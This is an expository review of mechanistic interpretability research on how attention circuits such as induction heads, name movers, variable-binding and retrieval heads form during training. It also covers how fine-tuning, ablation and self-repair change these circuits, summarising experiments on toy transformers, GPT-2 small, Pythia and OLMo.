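Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found that an easier, partial solution gets the process started when each part needs the others. His two-layer network read eight items with their labels, then had to choose from 32 possible labels for a ninth item that matched one of the eight. The network first learned to pick any of the eight labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The induction head appeared abruptly after this slow phase.

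Reddy describes the loss with a formula in which $L$ is the number of possible labels and $N$ the number in the context:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

Here $p$ is the strength of attention to the previous token, $m$ is the strength of matching, and $c$ is how strongly the output layer favours labels it receives from the context. Reddy uses different letters. All three start at zero, where the loss is log 32, or 3.47.

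At that point, changing $p$ or $m$ has no effect on the loss, because both act on it only through terms multiplied by $c$. But increasing $c$ immediately lowers the loss towards log 8, or 2.08, because it makes $z'$ larger, which rules out the 24 labels that are not in the context. Once $c$ is large, a small improvement in matching changes the loss a great deal, so $m$ and $p$ grow quickly.

The formula also predicts that this should fail when every possible label occurs in every context, because the initial slope for $c$ is proportional to $L - N$, which is then zero. Reddy tested this with eight labels and eight items. Only two of six runs of a simplified version of the network reached the right solution, and the other four converged to a worse one. The full network also became unreliable.

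For names, the slow phase corresponds to learning to copy the name of either person mentioned. This is useful on its own, and it gives the model an output stage that a more selective head can use later.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which the parts form. In their simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training. Three of these account for the finished induction head, and they always grow in the same order:

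1. **The output step.** Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, and that average includes the right label. The output layer can therefore start learning at once.
2. **The matching step.** The untrained first layer also averages over earlier positions, so the position of each label already contains a faint trace of the item before it. The second layer can learn to match on this trace.
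3. **The previous-token step.** Once matching and output work, making the trace clearer lowers the loss considerably, and the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

The head that acts first in the finished circuit therefore forms last. The faint trace also resolves the apparent deadlock, because it makes the first layer slightly useful before that layer has learned anything.

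The trace weakens as the context gets longer. According to the proof, the time needed for the output step grows in proportion to the number of item-label pairs, $N$, while the time for the whole induction head to form grows with $N^2$. Doubling a long list should therefore roughly quadruple the time the head takes to form.

The proof of the order assumes that all weights start at zero, that no two inputs overlap and that only the three important quantities, out of 19, can change. Muşat and colleagues also trained the model with all 19 free to change, and the induction head formed in much the same way. Standard transformers start from random weights, which might lead to a different order.

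### Attention as the slow part

Other studies also find that attention takes longest to learn. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) describes attention lagging behind the output layer in a shallow transformer trained to recognise simple artificial languages. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that attention improves gradually while the loss is still flat, and that intervening on attention changes the length of the plateau.

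In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the right attention pattern is known. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in a series of jumps, and at each jump the model learned which three bits mattered for one output. Models with different random starting weights learned the outputs in different orders.

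When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Without this help, and with 32 bits, it failed completely when each output depended on a moderate number of inputs, but it could still learn when that number was very small or very large.

The softmax function helps make the change sudden. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single attention layer that has to copy the previous token. As the training data increased past around 300 examples, the layer switched abruptly from attending to all tokens equally to attending to the previous one. Without softmax, the change was gradual. This theory concerns the amount of data rather than training time, so it doesn't directly predict when a head will form during a run.

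Models seem to need easier examples during training to learn longer chains of lookups. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained transformers to look up information in several steps. The models learned the task only when the data provided an implicit curriculum, and their attention heads then formed in a fixed sequence. *Assign and Add* (2026) derives a similar effect for a simplified model that can already add plain numbers. Training this model on sums that contain one variable pushes the second layer's attention towards a pattern that looks up the variable's value and passes it to the existing addition mechanism.

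### Two heads for the name task

The smallest model known to learn a version of the store sentence has one layer with two heads. Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start marker, two names, a repetition of one of them and a second marker. The right answer is the name that appears only once, so Mary should follow "John Mary John". The model has a vocabulary of six names plus the markers, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. With a single head, it could not choose between the two names. Splitting that head into two smaller ones, without adding parameters, raised accuracy to 100 percent.

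The first head attends to both original names and raises their logits. The second attends to the repeated name and the name that occurs only once. Its output mostly points along the difference between the two, raising the right name's logit and lowering the wrong one's. The table shows how these signals combine if each has a strength of 3 and the other four names have a logit of 0.

| Active heads (invented numbers) | Right name | Wrong name | Probability of the right name |
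|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Second only | 3 | −3 | 0.83 |
| Both | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.99 |

The two signals cancel for the wrong name. The first head adds nothing to the logit difference, which is 6 with or without it, so measuring only that difference would miss the head's contribution. It helps by making both names more likely than the four that were not mentioned. The heads' roles correspond to the two reductions in the loss, with one head supplying the names from the text and the other selecting between them.

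In the trained model, the separation is less clean, because the second head adds to the sum of the two names as well as to their difference.

One layer is enough here partly because the repeated name is always third. A head in the first layer can't use the result of an earlier comparison between names, but it can use the third position to identify the wrong answer. When Adhikari gave all names the same averaged vector, the second head still attended mainly to that position. A model trained without any position information reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

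Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, in which the second head depended on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query eliminated almost all correct answers. Removing it from the value lowered accuracy by about 93 percent, and removing it from the key by only 27 percent. In GPT-2 small, too, earlier heads affect the name movers mainly through the name movers' queries.

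Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a single task requires because those models have to do many things at once. The comparison with GPT-2 small doesn't test this fairly, because GPT-2 small handles names at varying positions in ordinary sentences. The artificial task has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two heads could handle a new name. Adhikari analysed only the finished models, so it is unknown when the two heads took on their separate roles.

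### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a model throughout its training. The task resembles a chain of references in a text. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and end with a query for `z`. The model must trace `z` to `q` to `b` to find the answer, 8.

Each program has 16 assignments, including misleading ones that form other chains or branch off from the right one. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs, with equal numbers of chains of one, two, three and four steps. It learned in three phases:

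| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Gives a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gives the digit from line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | Follows the chain |

The second-phase shortcut works because of how the researchers generated the programs. The first line always assigns a digit, because no variable exists yet for it to refer to. The generator was also more likely to extend long chains, with a probability proportional to the cube of their length, so a three-step chain was 27 times as likely to grow as a one-step chain. Long chains therefore tended to begin near the top. In this phase, the model was right over 90 percent of the time when the answer was on line 1.

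Wu and colleagues traced the finished mechanism by changing the digit at the start of a chain and patching the resulting states into the original run. When the answer was on a later line, information about the digit appeared on the right-hand side of one assignment after another along the chain in layers 6 to 9, and then reached the end of the program. Head 8.3 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model uses similar representations for different steps.

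When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the digit instead went straight to the final colon in an early layer. This direct route was active from the second phase until the end of training, and patching it changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time. The model kept this shortcut and added the chain-following mechanism for cases where the shortcut fails, but a similar shortcut for line 2 disappeared.

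Tests on unfamiliar programs support this account without relying on patching. The researchers varied the length of the programs from 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but fell sharply for answers on line 1 in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. If the model followed the chain in every program, accuracy should have been just as high for answers on line 1. When the answer was beyond the first two lines, the model could follow chains of 13 steps, although its training data had no chains longer than four.

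The model doesn't appear to store the values of all variables as it reads. Probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31 percent of the assigned values. This fits the findings on boxes, where models collected the information needed to answer a question without keeping a readable record of every box.

Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases at similar times. But the seeds changed only the random parts of training, and the middle phase depends on where the data generator happens to place the starts of long chains. If it placed them elsewhere, the model would probably learn a different shortcut, or none.

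### When a model learns the rule instead of the words

The shortcut in these programs depends on position. A model can also learn a shortcut based on which words usually have which role. Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied when a model goes beyond this and represents the role separately from the word.

They started from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which describes three kinds of attention heads in Llama3-70B. Symbol abstraction heads convert words into abstract roles, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles, and retrieval heads turn the predicted role back into a word.

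Li and Webb trained models the size of GPT-2 small on a simple pattern task. Given "fig oak fig, elm ash", the correct answer is "elm", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. Given "fig oak oak, elm ash", it is "ash", because the pattern is ABB. The actual sequences had no commas and used arbitrary tokens in new combinations each time.

The trained models developed symbol abstraction heads. At the third word of the example, these heads attend to the earlier word that matches it, and their output depends on the rule rather than on the particular words. The models did not develop the other two kinds of heads, and instead applied the rule by gradually transforming the state at the last position until it favoured the right word.

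### Measuring the rule with the flip rate

To measure how far a model represents the rule apart from the words, Li and Webb calculated the average state at the third word for many ABA examples and for matching ABB examples. On a new ABA text, they then changed the state $h$ at that word in every layer at once:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{ABA}} + \bar{h}_{\mathrm{ABB}}$$

The words stay the same, but if the model stores the rule as a general signal, it should now follow ABB and answer "ash". ABB texts received the reverse change. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

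Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. They report the flip rate at the point where a model's accuracy first reached 95 percent.

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary, with two rules | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
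| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so figures are directly comparable only within a row. The first row also differs in kind from the others, because the models memorised the very few examples they had and failed on new ones. Their lack of a general rule is therefore unsurprising. With 100 words and two rules, by contrast, the models did well on new examples even though the flip rate was only 5 percent.

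The last row shows the same thing more clearly. During training, some words appeared only in role A and others only in role B. Models trained entirely on such words were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles in the test, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed, although they too could have relied on fixed roles during training.

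A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one because the method assumes that the rule is a fixed vector added to the state. A model that stored the rule another way could have a flip rate of zero and still represent it in general terms. The failures with reversed roles are important support because they don't depend on this assumption.

### A switch long after the task is solved

Models with small vocabularies eventually changed their method, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate was still low when accuracy first became high, and rose sharply only after much more training. In the standard model with 50 words, the flip rate rose about 6.5 times later than accuracy did.

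Li and Webb think that the models first relied on simple statistics about the words and later replaced them with a more general solution. The flip rate can't show whether the first solution disappeared. Wu and colleagues tested cases that only a shortcut handled and found the shortcut still operating under a general mechanism. Li and Webb did not run an equivalent test on these models.

A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the first stage. It took longer to reach high accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96 percent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. More capacity can therefore delay a general mechanism if the data allow another solution.

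### The same signs without attention

Several features of transformers seem well suited to this kind of task, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time. They gave each position its own MLP weights, made queries, keys and values identical, or replaced the usual query-key comparison with a small network. The flip rate was 100 percent in the first two cases and about 90 percent in the third.

They then trained a network of only MLP layers that took the whole sequence as a single input. It reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, but took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate fell as more words had fixed roles, as the transformer's did.

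The comparison is not exact. The MLP has no separate state for the third word, so the researchers had to add the rule vector to its entire internal state. This shows that the network represents the rule separately from the words, but not where it does so. The researchers also don't know how the network computes the rule. Every sequence had the same length, so each word always arrived at the same inputs. Such an MLP would have no obvious way to find a name that could be anywhere in a long story, a task that attention is good at.

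Li and Webb found similar effects on a task closer to entity tracking. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model must answer "tall". Here the flip rate measures how often switching the binding ID makes the model give the other person's attribute. This rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100 percent with larger ones. When each word kept a fixed role as either an entity or an attribute, the rate fell from 100 to 44 percent. An MLP without attention again reached 100 percent.

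### How far this applies to language models

The data in these experiments differ from ordinary text in ways that affect the results. Adhikari, Muşat and colleagues, and Li and Webb computed the training loss only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues used the usual next-token loss on whole programs, but the assignments were random, which left little to learn besides the format and the answer. In ordinary text, if a choice between two known names came up once in every 1,000 tokens, always choosing correctly instead of guessing evenly would lower the average loss by only 0.0007 nats.

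A language model also learns many things at once. Heads that detect repetition help with phrases, lists and code as well as names, so they may already exist when the model starts to use them for people. A circuit could then form more easily, or in a different order, than in a model that has to learn every part for one task. *Assign and Add* and Muşat's experiments with longer chains suggest this, since in both, easier examples prepare the model for harder ones.

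It is unclear whether ordinary text counts as diverse in Li and Webb's sense. It has a very large vocabulary, which favoured general mechanisms in their experiments. But its words tend to keep to their roles. In a sentence about baking, for example, a pie is usually the thing being baked. Some words are also far more common than others, while the artificial tasks mostly used all words equally often. When Reddy gave his classes frequencies similar to those of words in a language, the network memorised the labels of the common classes and used the context for the rare ones. A language model might likewise combine memorised associations with a general mechanism.

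Li and Webb looked for the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in Llama3-70B, but none of the small models developed them. This is further evidence of a gap between small and large models. Li and Webb suspect that these heads would form only if training included more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

Gopalani and Hu found that during the plateau, their small transformers tended to repeat the same output, and the internal states at different tokens became nearly parallel. They also found both effects early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, which is some encouraging evidence that the small-model results carry over to real language models. However, both effects are general signs that a model has not yet learned to use its context, and are not specific to names.

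## Checkpoints from the pretraining of language models

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Researchers can run the same tests on each copy to see when a circuit appears in a model that learns from ordinary text. Every Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints from a run of 300 billion tokens: one from before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens.

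### When induction heads appear

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that induction heads form in a sudden transition early in training. At the same point, the loss curve has a bump and models become much better at using earlier text to predict what follows. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna et al., 2024) places this transition at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens for models of all sizes.

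*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for the transition in three newer or larger models. OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE were trained on a different collection of text than Pythia 1B. Each test text contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, and ended with a second A. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the average attention it gave other positions.

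| Model | Three or more induction heads by | Previous checkpoint tested | Half of all heads favour the first token by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 1 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | None | 419 billion |

The Pythia result fits the earlier range. OLMo 1B took longer to reach three heads. OLMoE has no published checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed much earlier than that.

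The last column covers attention sinks, heads that put their attention on the first token regardless of content. In the two OLMo models, sinks became common 10 to 20 times later in training than induction heads. In OLMo 1B, they jumped from 7 to 70 percent of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, but in the other two models their share rose gradually. Attention patterns therefore don't reach their final form in a single transition.

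Even a sudden change can follow a long build-up. In Pythia 1B, the output of one future induction head varied along about 3 directions at 0.13 billion tokens and about 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still showed no sign of the induction pattern. It passed the test only at 6.3 billion tokens. This resembles the small models in which attention improved while the loss stayed flat. However, the number of directions rises for many kinds of specialisation, so Xu could not have used it to predict what the head would do.

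The heads that first performed induction were often not the ones that performed it at the end of training. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE attended to the right token about 160 times as much as to others, but by the end of training this ratio had fallen to 3 or less.

Xu also removed groups of these former induction heads. The heads that had become duplicate-token heads still mattered for induction, but those that had become attention sinks no longer did. Judging heads only by their current attention pattern would therefore miss some that still contribute to induction.

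### The name circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit for the store sentence through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 70 sentences, each paired with a version in which the other person does the giving.

Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so the researchers used the version of edge attribution introduced in "Have Faith in Faithfulness". It uses gradients to estimate the effect of a swap, roughly by multiplying the difference between the two signals a connection carries by how steeply the result changes with that signal. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of highest-scoring connections that reached at least 80 percent of the full model's performance.

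This method needs a model that can already do the task. At earlier checkpoints, the circuits it finds are mostly meaningless, so it can't show a partly formed circuit.

The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In every larger model traced, name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3 percent of training, and did so during or just before the improvement in performance. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, but the three or four checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens are too far apart to show reliably which kind of head comes first.

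Beyond a certain size, larger Pythia models did not learn the task sooner. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion, which were tested only on their answers, were about as slow as the one with 160 million. One possible reason is that training teaches skills in order of how often they are useful, and each skill was useful equally often for all the models because they were trained on the same data. Because they shared this data, the similar timing across sizes doesn't show that models trained on other text would follow the same schedule.

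Individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. The researchers suspect that self-repair, in which some heads compensate for the loss of others, contributes to this.

Circuits in larger models tended to change less from one checkpoint to the next. They also contained more components, with several heads sharing a role. Some circuits were still unstable late in training, including the one for a simple pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" and not "she".

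### Measuring the algorithm while the heads change

If the heads change, the method for finding the name might change too. To check this, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. They then used path patching to calculate a score for each step at many earlier checkpoints:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{total effect of all heads that could take part in the step}}$$

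Effects count by their size, whether they help or hurt. The researchers decided anew at each checkpoint which heads had the expected role:

| Step | Heads that count | Test for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of words already in the text | A score above 10 percent for copying or for suppressing copies |
| Directing the name movers | S-inhibition heads | Removing their position signal lowers the logit difference and moves the name movers' attention from the recipient to the giver |
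| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | An above-average score for either pattern, plus a check of the attention by eye |

Suppose three name movers change the logit difference directly by 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and heads with no known role change it by 1 in total. The score for the first step is then 3 / 4, or 75 percent. If the strongest name mover loses its role and a new one with the same effect replaces it, the score stays at 75 percent. If the replacement has the same effect but works in some other way, the score falls to 1.5 / 4, or about 38 percent.

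The real scores stayed level after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were above 70 percent for the first step and generally above 50 percent for the others, and none shifted sharply when heads changed roles. This is good evidence that new heads mostly took over existing functions.

The scores are less informative about how similar the new heads were to the old ones. A head can count as a name mover with a copying score just above 10 percent, while those in GPT-2 small scored above 95 percent. The test for the third step is also lenient, since many heads are above average. And with scores not far above 50 percent, heads without a known role could account for nearly half of a step. The researchers calculated the scores only once all the types of heads were present, so they can't be used to determine the order in which the steps formed.

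The finished circuit resembles the one in GPT-2 small but differs in some of its parts:

- In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers work against the right answer. Their counterparts in Pythia, the copy suppression heads, help. Both names already have high scores when these heads act, and they lower the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.
- The S-inhibition heads direct Pythia's name movers but not its copy suppression heads.
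- The smallest Pythia model that learns the task has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relies on induction heads to detect the repetition. The larger models use both.

### A late rise in retrieval heads

To answer a question about a long text, a model must find the relevant passage even if no phrase repeats. Heads that attend to such a passage and copy from it are called retrieval heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, followed them through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from 84 to 3,859 billion tokens. The test hid a sentence with a random passphrase in a long passage from a book and then asked for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if, at the answer, it attended most strongly to that sentence in more than a tenth of the trials.

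The number of retrieval heads stayed at about 100 until 2,014 billion tokens and then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. The induction and name mover heads in Pythia formed far earlier. Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, so a change that takes this much training could not appear in studies of Pythia.

About 100 retrieval heads already existed at the first checkpoint, so retrieval began before the jump. Bayram counts only 87 retrieval heads in the finished model, or between 81 and 95 with other text lengths. The checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so later training might have reduced the number, but the gap between the counts makes the size of the jump uncertain.

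In the finished model, switching off the 87 heads lowered accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while switching off 87 randomly chosen heads had no effect. This test was not run at the checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the model came to depend on the additional heads. The result also comes from a single training run.

### Copying, withholding and retrieval by class

Another circuit connects labels with what they stand for. Suppose a text puts the invented label "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each compliment, then gives a new complaint. A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "bar". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. Middle-layer heads store the class of each sentence, such as complaint, at the label that follows it. Later heads match the class of the new sentence to the stored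 classes and copy the label. This is much like a lookback, with the class serving as pointer and address.

In these models, a signal that some label has occurred twice makes the later heads attend more to the labels. Without this signal, they attend mostly to the first token of the text, so the model tends not to output a label. Duplicate-token heads, which are also part of the name circuit, supply part of the signal.

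The researchers tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 7B to see when these abilities form. Each test text had four labelled sentences, with either two labels used twice each or four different labels.

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint tested (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint tested (42 billion) |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at the first checkpoint tested |
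| Retrieving a label by class | Not by 4 trillion | Appears by 630 billion |

In the 1B model, 60 percent of texts without repetition still received a label at the third checkpoint, and 13 percent did at the fourth. In the 7B model, by 630 billion tokens, the right label had become more likely than a wrong one, with an accuracy of 67 percent.

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, with copying first, then withholding, then retrieval by class. Neither model shows the whole order, because the checkpoints examined show withholding emerging only in the 1B model and retrieval by class emerging only in the 7B model. Each figure is based on only 30 texts.

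They argue that the parts depend on each other in this order, because a model has nothing to withhold until it can copy. That is plausible, but such a reason is easy to find after seeing the order. In the induction heads that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the part that acts first formed last.

There is better evidence that repetition plays a role early in training. At the first 1B checkpoint, switching off 16 duplicate-token heads changed the model's slight preference for the right repeated label into a strong preference for a wrong one.

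### Shortcuts come first on natural text

The small model that learned to follow chains of variables began with a shortcut based on position. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a similar sequence in models trained on natural text. They asked OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they measured how well three strategies predicted the models' answers: choosing the name more common in the training data, choosing by position in the question, and choosing correctly.

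The models first favoured the more common name and then chose by position. The 32B model began to answer the question about area correctly at about 400 billion tokens, and the 13B model at about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models never progressed beyond choosing by position. At the earliest checkpoint, the more common name was the best predictor of the largest model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions of the task. Some versions lacked a phase, but the order was mostly the same.

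These questions test knowledge from training, not facts stated in the text, so the phases may not apply to tracking people in a story. The analysis also covers only the models' answers, so it could miss a circuit that can compare the countries but does not yet determine the answer.

### Changing the training

Checkpoints show when abilities appear and in what order, but not why. If copying appears before retrieval by class, retrieval may need copying, or it may be harder to learn. Both could also depend on some third development. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to intervene during training, as Singh and colleagues did when they supplied parts of an induction head ready-made.

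Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on text from the OLMo-2 collection, replacing a small share of the text with correct comparisons between countries. They kept all the data mixtures the same total size and trained three models on each.

| Share of added comparisons | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | The common name, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | The common name, then briefly position, then the right answer from about step 2,500 |
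| 1% | The common name, then the right answer within 1,000 steps |

A model can therefore reach the right answer without going through the position phase. The phase lasts when the data contain too few examples that reward a better strategy.

The researchers also selected text so that all countries were mentioned about equally often. This weakened the early preference for common names, and the models learned the comparison sooner. This result is a little harder to interpret because choosing text by country also changes its topics. The researchers could only observe the phases in the large OLMo-2 models, so the causal evidence comes from the small models.

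When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch on their label task, it developed the signal that controls withholding only if training penalised retrieval in some cases. So the ability to copy isn't enough for withholding, which also depends on what the training data penalise.

So far, the evidence from pretraining shows only when the parts of the name circuit appear and in what order. Tigges and colleagues did not intervene in the training of the Pythia models, so it is still unknown whether name movers can form without induction heads. An experiment could test this by suppressing induction heads throughout a training run and checking whether name movers still appear at the usual point.

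### Training the name circuit further

Training a finished model further takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, continued training GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about the store. The average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data, and to 26.8 after 100.

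Most of the gain came from heads already in the circuit. After three passes, newly recruited heads accounted for 2.2 of the circuit's logit difference of 11.5. The existing name movers attended less to the giver and wrote the recipient's name more strongly. Head 10.10, formerly a backup, became a regular name mover. Even the negative name movers became stronger. As in Prakash and colleagues' study of the box circuit, further training mainly improved an existing mechanism.

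The researchers then trained the original model on sentences with wrong endings, in two separate experiments:

- **A name from outside the text.** The sentence about Mark giving flowers to Rebecca now ended with "Stephanie". The name movers lost their ability to copy the recipient's name, and the S-inhibition heads turned them away from both names in the text.
- **The giver's own name.** The sentence now ended with "Mark". After five passes, the logit difference had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the giver, and the negative name movers switched to suppressing the giver.

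In both cases, most of the damage was in heads from the original circuit. This makes sense if gradient descent most readily changes the parts that already strongly affect the answer, as in the toy model by Singh and colleagues.

Finally, Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on correct sentences. The original mechanism returned within a few passes and was stronger than before. They call this neuroplasticity and found the same pattern in a second task, choosing a later year.

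The model may have recovered quickly in large part because the damage left some of the circuit intact. After three passes with outside names, it still ranked "Mary" first in one test sentence, with a logit of 21.7 against 21.4 for "Elizabeth". Retraining therefore started from a weakened circuit, whereas pretraining has to build one from random weights.

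## Backup, opposing and shared components

GPT-2 small is less orderly than the four-step account of the store sentence, in which each class of attention head has one job. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

They picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

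### How an ablation understates a head's importance

Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a model to make up for a part that researchers have removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one whole attention layer, another compensated.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup masks the effect of removing heads from the name circuit. They removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal.

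| GPT-2 small | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.57 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, backup heads held fixed | 1.72 |

In the simple ablation, the name movers appear to supply 0.28 of the 2.57, or 11 percent. With the backup heads held fixed, the drop is 0.85, or 33 percent. Even this may be too low, because other parts of the model could still compensate.

Backup heads are also easy to miss, since removing one from the intact model changes little. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect increases when the name movers are removed. It scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and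 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The comparison somewhat favors Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads by their influence after the same removal.

### Rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds directly to the correct word's logit, with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2 when its output is replaced, self-repair is 0.3.

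Self-repair occurred in several families of models when an attention head was removed, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect requires no response from any other head or neuron. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no later components to influence

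$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 percent rescaling cancels more than half of the head's effect. Rescaling distorts a logit difference less, because it acts only on the gap between the two names. For a gap of 3, the rescaling term is 0.06 instead of 0.30.

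Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough. They used only the 2 percent of words where each head had the largest direct effect, and limited the share for each word to between 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Other experiments suggest that rescaling plays a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues prevented it, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80 percent of their increase in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation to rescaling in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, they used a true-or-false task and swapped in states from another sentence, which does not necessarily shorten the vector.

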